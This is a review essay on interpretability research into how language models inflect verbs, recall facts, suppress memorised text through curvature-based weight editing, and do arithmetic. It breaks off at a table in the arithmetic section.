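Some features seem to track the form of a verb. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features found in language models, lists one from an early layer of Gemma-2-2B that another language model automatically labelled "the past tense of verbs, particularly those ending in 'd'". Even if the label is accurate, it doesn't show that the feature is specific to regular verbs, because irregular forms such as "said", "told" and "had" also end in "d". Blackwell's "-ed" feature also shows that a feature can respond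 to an ending without helping to produce it.

*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) compared the parts of a model that handle regular and irregular verbs. The task was mainly subject-verb agreement, as in "Alice walks" and "Alice and Bob walk". In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 heads were enough to come close to the full model's accuracy on the simplest sentences. The circuit for irregular verbs needed 97 heads. A few heads mattered in every version of the task, so the larger circuit was not a separate route.

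Africa suggests that irregular verbs need more heads because the model has to memorise their forms. However, one of the examples is "eats", which is just as regular as "walks", since "eat" is irregular only in the past. Adding an introductory word such as "Surprisingly" to sentences without irregular verbs also increased the number of heads to 82. The search considered only attention heads and added them one by one, so it could have missed smaller circuits and any contribution from the MLP layers. The results provide little evidence about how GPT-2 stores irregular forms.

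### Invented words in other languages

Tests in other languages help show whether models have learned to inflect words in general or mainly follow the patterns they have seen most often. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the plurals of invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, and compared their answers with those of 40 native speakers of each language. The models were about as accurate as the speakers, and they were more accurate in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek.

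Pantelidou and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of speakers, which they use as a stand-in for the amount of training text. But by their measure, English and Spanish also have the simplest grammar of the four languages. The higher scores in English and Spanish therefore fit both explanations, which predict different rankings only for Catalan and Greek.

The test also can't distinguish applying a rule from using analogy. Pantelidou and colleagues made the nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "rospital" and "mucumber". A model could produce "rospitals" solely from the word's similarity to "hospitals".

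Spanish verbs are a harder test. "Pongo" (I put) has an irregular stem that also appears in subjunctive forms like "pongas", while "pones" (you put) has the regular stem. Neither sound nor meaning explains why these forms share a stem. In an earlier study, Andrew Nevins and colleagues gave 107 Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb, such as "lluso" and "llutes", and asked for a third. For the subjunctive, the irregular pattern gives "llusas", while keeping the stem of "llutes" gives "llutas". People used the irregular stem only 33% of the time.

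Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, tested small transformers trained only on Spanish verb forms on the same verbs. These networks read one sound at a time, so tokenisation was not a problem. They used the irregular stem in 43–49% of their answers. In two of the three training mixtures, they were also more likely to use it when the invented verb resembled a real irregular one. This resemblance made no difference to people's answers. Like GPT-J, these networks seem to have relied on similarity in a way that people did not.

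In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), the same researchers compared five network designs. Some learned which forms of real verbs share the irregular stem, but none extended the pattern to invented verbs as people did. The better designs extended it from one subjunctive form to another but not to the "I" form, where people were most willing to use it.

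They also varied how many of the training verbs were irregular. When 90% were irregular, all five designs got 88–90% of irregular forms right on verbs they had not seen, but only 24–29% of regular forms. The networks did badly on whichever kind of verb was rare, so regular verbs had no special status. This happened without any damage to the networks, unlike the similar reversal that Krauska and Feldman found. A default rule, as dual-route theory describes it, should not depend on being the most common pattern. However, the networks had only about 23 regular verbs to learn from in this condition, which may have been too few to learn any rule. Rarity also does not explain every error. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) traced a large share of networks' past-tense mistakes in Japanese to one rare class of irregular verbs, and removing that class from training helped more than removing all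 the irregular verbs.

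## How a model recalls a fact, and why the fact is hard to locate

Researchers have studied how language models recall facts much more closely than how they inflect verbs. If a model has a separate route for stored items, it should use that route to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) use this prompt to illustrate their experiments in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, and it also illustrates the usual account of recall well.

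### From a name to an answer

On the usual account, the model produces "German" in three stages:

1. In the earliest layers, attention heads gather information from all the tokens of the name at the last one.
2. MLP layers add attributes of Merkel to that token's vector, perhaps "Germany", "chancellor" and "German".
3. Information about "mother tongue" reaches the final token, "is". Attention heads in later layers then transfer the matching attribute from the name to "is".

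This account comes from work done in 2022 and 2023. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced facts to particular layers, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) worked out the order of events. Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 facts for each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked the final token from receiving information from the subject's name, several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt at earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The final token therefore receives information from the rest of the prompt before it receives any from the subject's name.

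To see what the MLP layers add, they converted the vector at the end of the name into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man" the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

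The evidence for the last stage is less clear. In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, at least one attention layer's output at the final token ranked the answer first, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer (39% for GPT-J), the weights of a single head linked the name to the answer. So even in the original account, facts were not stored only in MLP layers.

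Newer models complicate the account further. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models using three kinds of intervention. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most. In Qwen models, restoring the output of early attention layers after disrupting the name did more to recover the answer. But when the researchers restored everything and disrupted one component again, the MLP layers looked far more important. In one Qwen model, disrupting the most influential MLP layer removed 84% of the recovery, compared with 8% for attention. Zeroing whole blocks of layers again suggested that attention mattered more. Choe and colleagues trust this last method more because information can get around a single disrupted attention layer.

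The components also work in combination. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring any single MLP layer had an effect of about 0.03 or less, so a search for one important layer would have found almost nothing in the MLPs. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78, and adding the attention in layer 0 raised this to 0.94.

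To recall a fact that changes over time, a model also needs the date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two ways the date affects the answer in four open models. It can change the vector at the subject's name, or it can reach the final token directly, where MLP layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models use both paths for most questions, and the contributions add up. Both parallel paths are part of recalling facts, so finding two paths in a model does not mean that one of them is for rules.

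Models do not seem to look up chains of facts strictly in order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that require up to four facts in sequence. For the longest questions, the final answer could become readable in Llama 3's activity at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing changes it

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Tumurchuluun and colleagues later used for verb tense. They added the noise to the subject's name:

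tracing effect = probability of the answer with noise and one place restored − probability with noise alone

In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some MLP layers at the end of the name recovers most of that probability, those layers carry information that leads to "Seattle". Tracing showed the largest average effects in early-to-middle MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues chose such layers for ROME, a method for changing facts. ROME adds what amounts to one new key and value to a single MLP layer, so that the subject's name leads to a different answer.

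ROME's success seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If the inference is right, editing a fact should work best at the layer where tracing locates it, but they found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

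ROME may succeed too often for this to be a fair test. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In many of these, the layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

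A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase and colleagues suggest that changing one layer can override information the model accumulates in others. Tracing may still correctly identify where the model's activity contains information about the fact, but that is a different question from where changing the weights will alter the answer.

### Several paths to the same answer

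Hochman and colleagues looked for the layers that a model needs in order to turn a name into an answer. For the Merkel prompt, their procedure works like this:

1. They copy the activity at the name from one layer into every later layer, which freezes it there. They then find the earliest layer at which the frozen activity still produces "German". In their illustration, this is layer 9.
2. They run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which produces "English", and save the activity at the name.
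3. They feed Merkel's initial vector directly into a later layer, and give the skipped layers the activity from the Gates prompt. If the answer is still "German", Merkel's vector did not need the skipped layers. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 fails but jumping to layer 4 works.
4. From layer 4 they look for the next longest jump that works, which is to layer 8, and continue until the name needs no further processing.

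To look for an alternative path, they repeated the search without the limit from step 1, which let the path extend into much later layers. They applied the procedure to 2,000 facts in each of two models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average last layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main path: average length, counting the initial vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
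| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average last layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |

In most cases, the name has to pass through several layers, so no single layer looks up the fact. The paper describes these paths as "non-contiguous", which fits Qwen much better than Llama. Two-thirds of Llama's main paths skip no layers and consist of the first few layers in order.

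The vector at the end of a path is often not enough to recall the fact either. When Hochman and colleagues kept only that vector and gave all earlier layers the activity from the other prompt, Llama stopped producing the answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56%. Other parts of the prompt must also have been using information from the name at intermediate layers.

The alternative paths are good evidence that a model can compute the same answer in more than one way, but weaker evidence that it normally does. Hochman and colleagues note that the later layers may do this work only when an experiment forces them to, and that the capacity may be left over from training. The position of these paths also depends on the method. They ended around three to four layers later when the skipped layers received a frozen copy of the name's own activity instead of activity from the other prompt.

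For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative one produced another working path. Paths with interchangeable parts like these may not count as separate routes. Backup paths also make it harder to interpret an ablation that has no effect.

### Different weights for different questions

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models draw on the same stored information to answer different kinds of question, such as open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They followed a seven-billion-parameter model through training. If the formats shared stored information, then once the model could supply a fact in one format and was generally competent in another, it should have been able to supply the fact in both. In 47.9% of the cases tested, it could not do so by the expected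 point.

They then searched finished models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries, removing such a set from a seven-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

This is strong evidence that some of the parts a model uses to recall a fact are specific to the form of the question. The formats could still share a common store, which this search would have missed because it penalised any set of parts whose removal affected other formats. When the researchers let a model reason in writing before it answered, it recovered much of the lost accuracy, apparently by using the parts for other formats.

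The best evidence for precise localisation comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). They looked for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation, and found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing the sign of one neuron's activity and tripling its strength reduced the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama to 12% of its normal level, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. Of 200 neurons, each matched to a different subject, 131 passed a test of this kind.

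Yona and colleagues also replaced the subject's name with "X" and switched on the subject's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another subject's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each subject, so the 63.3% may be somewhat too high. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested.

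These neurons seem to identify the subject rather than contain facts about it. The Obama neuron responds to misspellings of the name, and suppressing it affects the model's recall of many facts about him at once. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to information held elsewhere. Some may be less specific, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron in the researchers' list, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Those neurons may be responding to the final word of the name.

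### Whether the machinery is special to facts

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers store each fact. They found these neurons by measuring how strongly the probability of the answer depended on each neuron's activity. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to grammar, where a rule determines the right answer.

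Niu and colleagues studied how BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, chooses between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". Using the method, they found just two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. Grammatical patterns were about as concentrated as facts, and the neurons for both were in the top layers. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

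But suppressing the two neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's answers, so they did not control the choice. The method has also been unreliable for facts, with success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% in tests that Niu and colleagues cite.

ROME changed facts much more reliably, but the changes were narrow. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when a prompt began with Rome, the model still said it was the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge, and that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism.

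The similarity between facts and grammar could also come from the method. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies Dai's method to 20 factual prompts with answers as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons appeared in the results for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whereas neurons that stored individual facts should have differed from prompt to prompt. Switching off the neurons that the method ranked highest raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Three of the recurring neurons have the same layer and number as neurons that Niu and colleagues found in GPT-2 for masculine pronouns like "himself". This suggests that the method picks out neurons with a broad influence on the output, whatever the task. If so, it cannot show whether facts and grammar share a store.

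The wider idea that MLP layers store facts does not depend on this method and is still common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the experimental evidence for it as strong. For example, Geva and colleagues measured the 88% loss of attributes by cancelling whole layers. Their result shows that early MLP layers are important for recalling facts in GPT-2, but they did not test whether the model could still apply a rule without those layers.

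The other experiments on facts did not test arithmetic or invented verbs either. Elhelo and colleagues checked that other facts survived their ablations, and Yona and colleagues checked other subjects. Together, these studies describe recall in some detail, but they have not isolated a store of facts that can be removed while rules remain intact.

Many of the test items also don't test stored facts alone. One prompt in Hase and colleagues' dataset is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and a model could work out "Spain" from the name. It could also guess "German" from the sound of "Merkel". Testing the model with an invented German-sounding name would show how much of its answer comes from such a pattern, just as testing it with "wug" does for the past tense.

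## Removing memorised text by editing a model's weights

In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues came closer than the studies of factual recall to removing stored items while leaving rules intact. They split some of a model's weights into components, estimated how much the model's predictions depended on each one across ordinary text, and deleted those that mattered least. They did this without looking for where the model stores any particular passage.

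### Why memorised examples look sharp alone and flat together

A model's loss is its prediction error, which training tries to reduce. Loss curvature is how sharply that error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Close to a trained model's weights, roughly:

rise in loss = ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

Word-for-word recall often depends on some weights having precise values, so a small change in the wrong direction spoils it. Earlier work therefore linked memorised examples with high curvature of the loss.

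A direction that is sharply curved for one memorised passage can be nearly flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples, and one is a memorised passage that depends on a direction of its own. In that direction, the curvature is 100 for the passage and zero for the other 999 examples. In another direction, which the model needs for grammar, the curvature is 2 for every example. For the passage alone, its own direction is 50 times as sharp as the grammar direction, but averaged over all the examples, its curvature is only 0.1, a twentieth of the grammar direction's.

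Low average curvature therefore identifies weights that matter to few examples. Those weights could store a memorised passage or implement a rule that the model seldom uses.

### The edit on a matrix of four weights

Measuring curvature directly is impractical for a large model. A table of weights with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs holds 40 million weights, and a full account of their curvature would need a number for every pair of weights, or 1,600 trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables:

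- A records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, averaged over a sample of text.
- G records the same for the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each output changed.

K-FAC simplifies by ignoring interactions between layers and treating a layer's inputs and gradients as independent of each other (*AI Engram*, 2026).

The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute A and G.
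2. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each table. Each has a strength (eigenvalue), written μ for A and λ for G.
3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, each of which connects one input direction to one output direction. A component's curvature is λ × μ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

The smallest possible example has two inputs and two outputs:

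- output 1 = 3 × input 1 + 1 × input 2
- output 2 = 1 × input 1 + 3 × input 2

Suppose the two inputs usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot (μ = 9) and their difference varies little (μ = 1). Suppose also that the loss is slightly more sensitive to output 1 (λ = 3) than to output 2 (λ = 2).

| Component | Curvature | Share of total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of inputs to output 1 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 54% | Yes |
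| Sum of inputs to output 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 36% | Yes |
| Difference of inputs to output 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6% | No |
| Difference of inputs to output 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4% | No |

After the edit, both outputs equal 2 × input 1 + 2 × input 2. An ordinary input, such as 1 and 1, still gives 4 and 4. An unusual input, such as 1 and −1, now gives 0 and 0 instead of 2 and −2. If the model produced that input only for one memorised passage, this layer would no longer respond to the passage. The edit changes all four weights and sets none to zero, so it removes combinations of weights rather than individual ones.

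The ranking does not account for a component's size, although deleting a large component does more damage than deleting a small one with the same curvature. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public coding project, proposes multiplying the curvature by the square of the component's size, but lists no results for that version.

### How much recitation the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They changed two of the three weight tables in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations, none of which had been used to design the edit.

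The edit was compared with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet, an existing method, takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. The other method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a weight table into components according to how strongly each one amplifies its input, then deletes the weakest. It needs only the weights, not a sample of text.

| | Passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
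|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means the edited model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens instead of 19, so the edit makes it somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text too.

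The edited model usually wrote something fluent in place of the memorised text. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it placed Privet Drive in London. After "Double, double toil and trouble", it repeated "toil and trouble" instead of continuing with the next line, about the fire and the cauldron. BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat the word "measure" when given a memorised passage.

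A model that fails to recite a passage may still store it. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts slightly, the average run of correctly recited tokens rose from 6.6 to 13.3. They let the model choose only its most probable token at each step. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, used a tougher test on a different edit. They generated 21 continuations for each of 634 memorised passages, using several ways of choosing tokens, and could still recover 24% of the passages at least approximately. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit removes memories completely, and they expect some to return with further training.

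### What else the edit damages

Editing the weights affects other abilities to varying degrees. The middle column shows the range of scores across several tests of each kind of ability, as a share of the unedited model's score.

| Kind of task | Share of accuracy kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
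| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Recitation | 3–16% | Memorised passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

The two versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, make the best comparison because they cover the same subject matter. The edited model lost 13 percentage points when it had to recall the answer and only 4 when it could find the answer in a Wikipedia article. This is good evidence that the edit harms recall beyond any general loss of skill at answering questions.

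The evidence that logic survives is more mixed. Three of the tests require a model to keep track of objects as people swap them. The unedited model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2% with three, five and seven objects, when guessing would give about 33%, 20% and 14%. Its scores barely changed after the edit, but this is weak evidence that the ability survived because the unedited model did little better than guessing. Puzzles about who is lying are more informative, because the unedited model got 82.4% of them right. The edited model got 82.8%. The improvement on true-or-false expressions was 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be luck.

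Merullo and colleagues also included Boar Etruscan, an invented language that works like Pig Latin. The prompt supplies the rules, and the model has to apply them because it cannot rely on memorised vocabulary. The task resembles an invented-word test, except that a child who says "gutches" must have learned the plural rule beforehand. Success on Boar Etruscan therefore shows that a model can follow instructions, but gives little evidence of where it stores rules it learned in training.

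Arithmetic does require a model to have learned something beforehand, and the edit badly impaired it. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder test of multi-step sums, outside the range in the table, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. The edit may have removed memorised sums or the mechanisms for precise calculation, and these results don't show which.

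Recitation comes last partly because the test requires every token to be correct. If the edited model got each token of a quotation right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all eight tokens only 17% of the time. For a 48-token passage, even 93% accuracy per token would give an exact match only 3% of the time. Both results are close to the observed scores, and 80% is about the share of accuracy that the model kept on questions answered from memory, many of which need only a word or two. The calculation is rough because real errors are not independent, since one wrong token can lead to others. But it suggests that the gap between 16% for quotations and 74–86% for facts greatly exaggerates how much more the edit damaged recall of quotations than recall of facts.

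### Rare facts and seldom-used rules

Merullo and colleagues compared 26 kinds of fact to see which survived. Accuracy on a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by only a few points, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value.

The edit damaged recall of the rarest kinds of fact far more than recall of the most common. However, the ordering from rare to common is rough, because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data and from a measure that follows frequency only loosely. The kinds of fact also differ in other ways, such as how often the answer changes. A company's chief executive, for instance, changes more often than a country's largest city. Comparing famous companies with obscure ones would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the type of fact.

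Still, the method should produce an effect of frequency. Text that relies on a common fact appears many times in the sample used to calculate average curvature, so the weights behind that fact look important and the edit keeps them. Frequent repetition could protect a famous text in the same way. The edited model still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly, although a single example is weak evidence.

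In people, frequency affects irregular verbs more than regular ones. Merullo and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency on items that language models store. They did not compare common sums with rare ones, so their results do not show whether frequency also affects the use of rules.

There is theoretical reason to think that some rules would not escape. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, solved a linear model with two kinds of input. Useful features predict the right answer. "Barcode" features are random numbers that identify a training example but predict nothing, and the learner uses them to fit wrong labels. With d barcode features and m training examples (less one for each useful feature), deleting the barcodes after training has this effect:

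reduction in error on new cases = variance of the label noise × d / (m − d − 1)

With d = 100 barcodes and m = 400, the reduction is about a third of the noise variance. But the learner has to identify the barcodes from the data. If a useful feature's variance is less than 1 + √(d/m) times that of a barcode (1.5 times here), its direction can't be distinguished from theirs. Deleting low-curvature directions then removes part of a valid rule along with the memorised noise.

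*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) try to protect a model's existing abilities by confining new changes to low-curvature directions, on the reasoning that those abilities depend little on these directions. If rare facts do depend on them, such changes could overwrite those facts unless the text used to measure curvature includes them.

### Exceptions to a pattern in image classifiers

Removing a memorised licence reveals little about exceptions like "went", because the licence does not contradict any rule. Image classifiers allow a closer test, because a researcher can give some training images the wrong label. A network can fit those labels only by memorising them, and each one conflicts with a pattern the network has learned from the other images.

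Merullo and colleagues trained such a classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing the memorised labels made the network apply the general pattern to these images, much as a child who cannot recall "held" says "holded". This is stronger evidence than the language-model results that exceptions are stored separately, because the exceptions and the pattern concern the same kind of image.

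Bernstein and colleagues confirmed the basic effect in a smaller image network, for which they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly instead of relying on K-FAC. In one experiment, they added 500 images of random noise to the training set. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, the network classified real photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, however, no choice of directions separated the photographs from the noise images.

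When 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, the result depended on which images were used to measure curvature. When curvature was measured only on correctly labelled images, the sharpest directions across the whole network favoured the true categories. When it was measured on a sample of all the training images, that network-wide separation disappeared, although some individual layers still showed it. Researchers may therefore need to know which examples are exceptions before they can use curvature to separate them cleanly.

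The averaging explanation also fitted some exceptions better than others. The noise images contributed mainly to low-curvature directions, as the explanation predicts. But in the first layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to directions of every curvature. An irregular verb is more like a mislabelled photograph than a noise image, since "went" appears in the same kinds of sentence as "walked".

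Bernstein and colleagues then turned to small transformers that had to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. When trained on too few rules, the transformers memorised them and became worse at inferring new ones. Deleting low-curvature directions from one MLP layer made them worse at the memorised rules but better at new ones, recovering about half of the ability they had lost since their best point in training. Doing the same to the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse.

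### Whether memory and reasoning have separate pathways

The language-model results fit a spectrum of abilities, with arithmetic and facts between the extremes, much better than the popular reading that memory and reasoning run through completely separate pathways. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary from the company behind the research, presents the abilities as such a spectrum. It also lends some support to the popular reading by describing how directions that mainly support memorisation can be separated from those that support general computation. The summary connects this work to Andrej Karpathy's proposal to strip knowledge from models and keep a "cognitive core".

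The edit produced a dissociation in only one direction. Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature components and kept the high-curvature ones, but did not report the reverse edit. If recitation relies on general mechanisms, as *Reason to Rote* suggests, a model would probably stop reciting passages without its high-curvature components.

Curvature may not be essential to the result either. The SVD edit changed only layer 21 and removed almost as much recitation, with a slightly smaller rise in perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the components SVD keeps happen to align with the high-curvature ones. K-FAC clearly did better on unseen quotations in a smaller model with one billion parameters, which completed 27.7% of them after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. But the benchmark results cover only K-FAC and BalancedSubnet, so it is unclear whether the SVD edit would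 also spare logic and harm arithmetic.

Other kinds of damage also impair recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads from three models reduced recitation by 44–94% without making them worse at predicting the text used to choose the heads. Removing different sets of heads had this effect. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added random noise to the first layer of models from six families. Later layers corrected some of the disturbance, but less of it when the text was memorised. These results suggest that exact recitation is fragile and does not depend on one removable store.

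The choice of layers makes the gradient harder to interpret. Calculating curvature requires no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used such examples to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete. They tested the edit on other passages, so the fall to 3.4% is a fair measure of how well it suppresses recitation. But they selected the edit because it was especially damaging to recitation, and one tuned to damage arithmetic might have put the tasks in a different order.

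BalancedSubnet is the clearest evidence that the gradient depends on the edit. It cut recitation of the training passages to 6.0%, but the model kept 98% of its closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA and 90% of its accuracy on GSM8K. A model can therefore lose many memorised passages while keeping most of its facts and arithmetic. The greater losses under K-FAC show that facts and arithmetic depend on seldom-used weights, but they don't show that these abilities share a mechanism with recitation.

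BalancedSubnet reversed the pattern on TriviaQA, lowering the model's score by 5 points when it had an article to read and by 1 point when it did not. This looks like half of a double dissociation between reading an answer and remembering it, but the differences are small, and the article may have triggered the edited model's tendency to produce nonsense when given familiar text.

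## Arithmetic: a rule or a collection of remembered patterns

The weight edit that stopped a model from reciting passages also damaged its arithmetic, either by removing memorised sums or by disrupting a method of calculation. To tell which, researchers have to find out how models add. Most have studied small numbers, because many models treat every whole number up to several hundred as one token and so produce the answer in a single step. But a model could have memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so evidence that it uses a rule has to come from its internal activity.

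### Many narrow heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and set everything else to its average activity, the model still favoured the right answer 96% as strongly as before. In each later MLP layer, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough.

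Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or to particular digits. This table shows how such patterns could single out 158. The range pattern comes from the model, and the other two are made-up examples.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | Patterns matched |
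|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 165 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

No single pattern identifies the answer, and each one also applies to other calculations. For example, more than 4,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300 have a result between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of patterns a "bag of heuristics".

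They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, but the test was lenient for broad patterns. It required a 60% overlap between the sums that most activated a neuron and the sums that fitted the pattern. Half of all sums begin with an even number, so a neuron with no preference for even numbers would already overlap with that pattern by about 50%.

Their ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the heuristics for a particular sum, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The heuristics explain mistakes less well. Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than sums it got right, although together those heuristics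 gave the correct answer slightly less support.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that models use a more unified method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. All three represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as this table shows for 36 + 59:

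| Steps in the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the answer |
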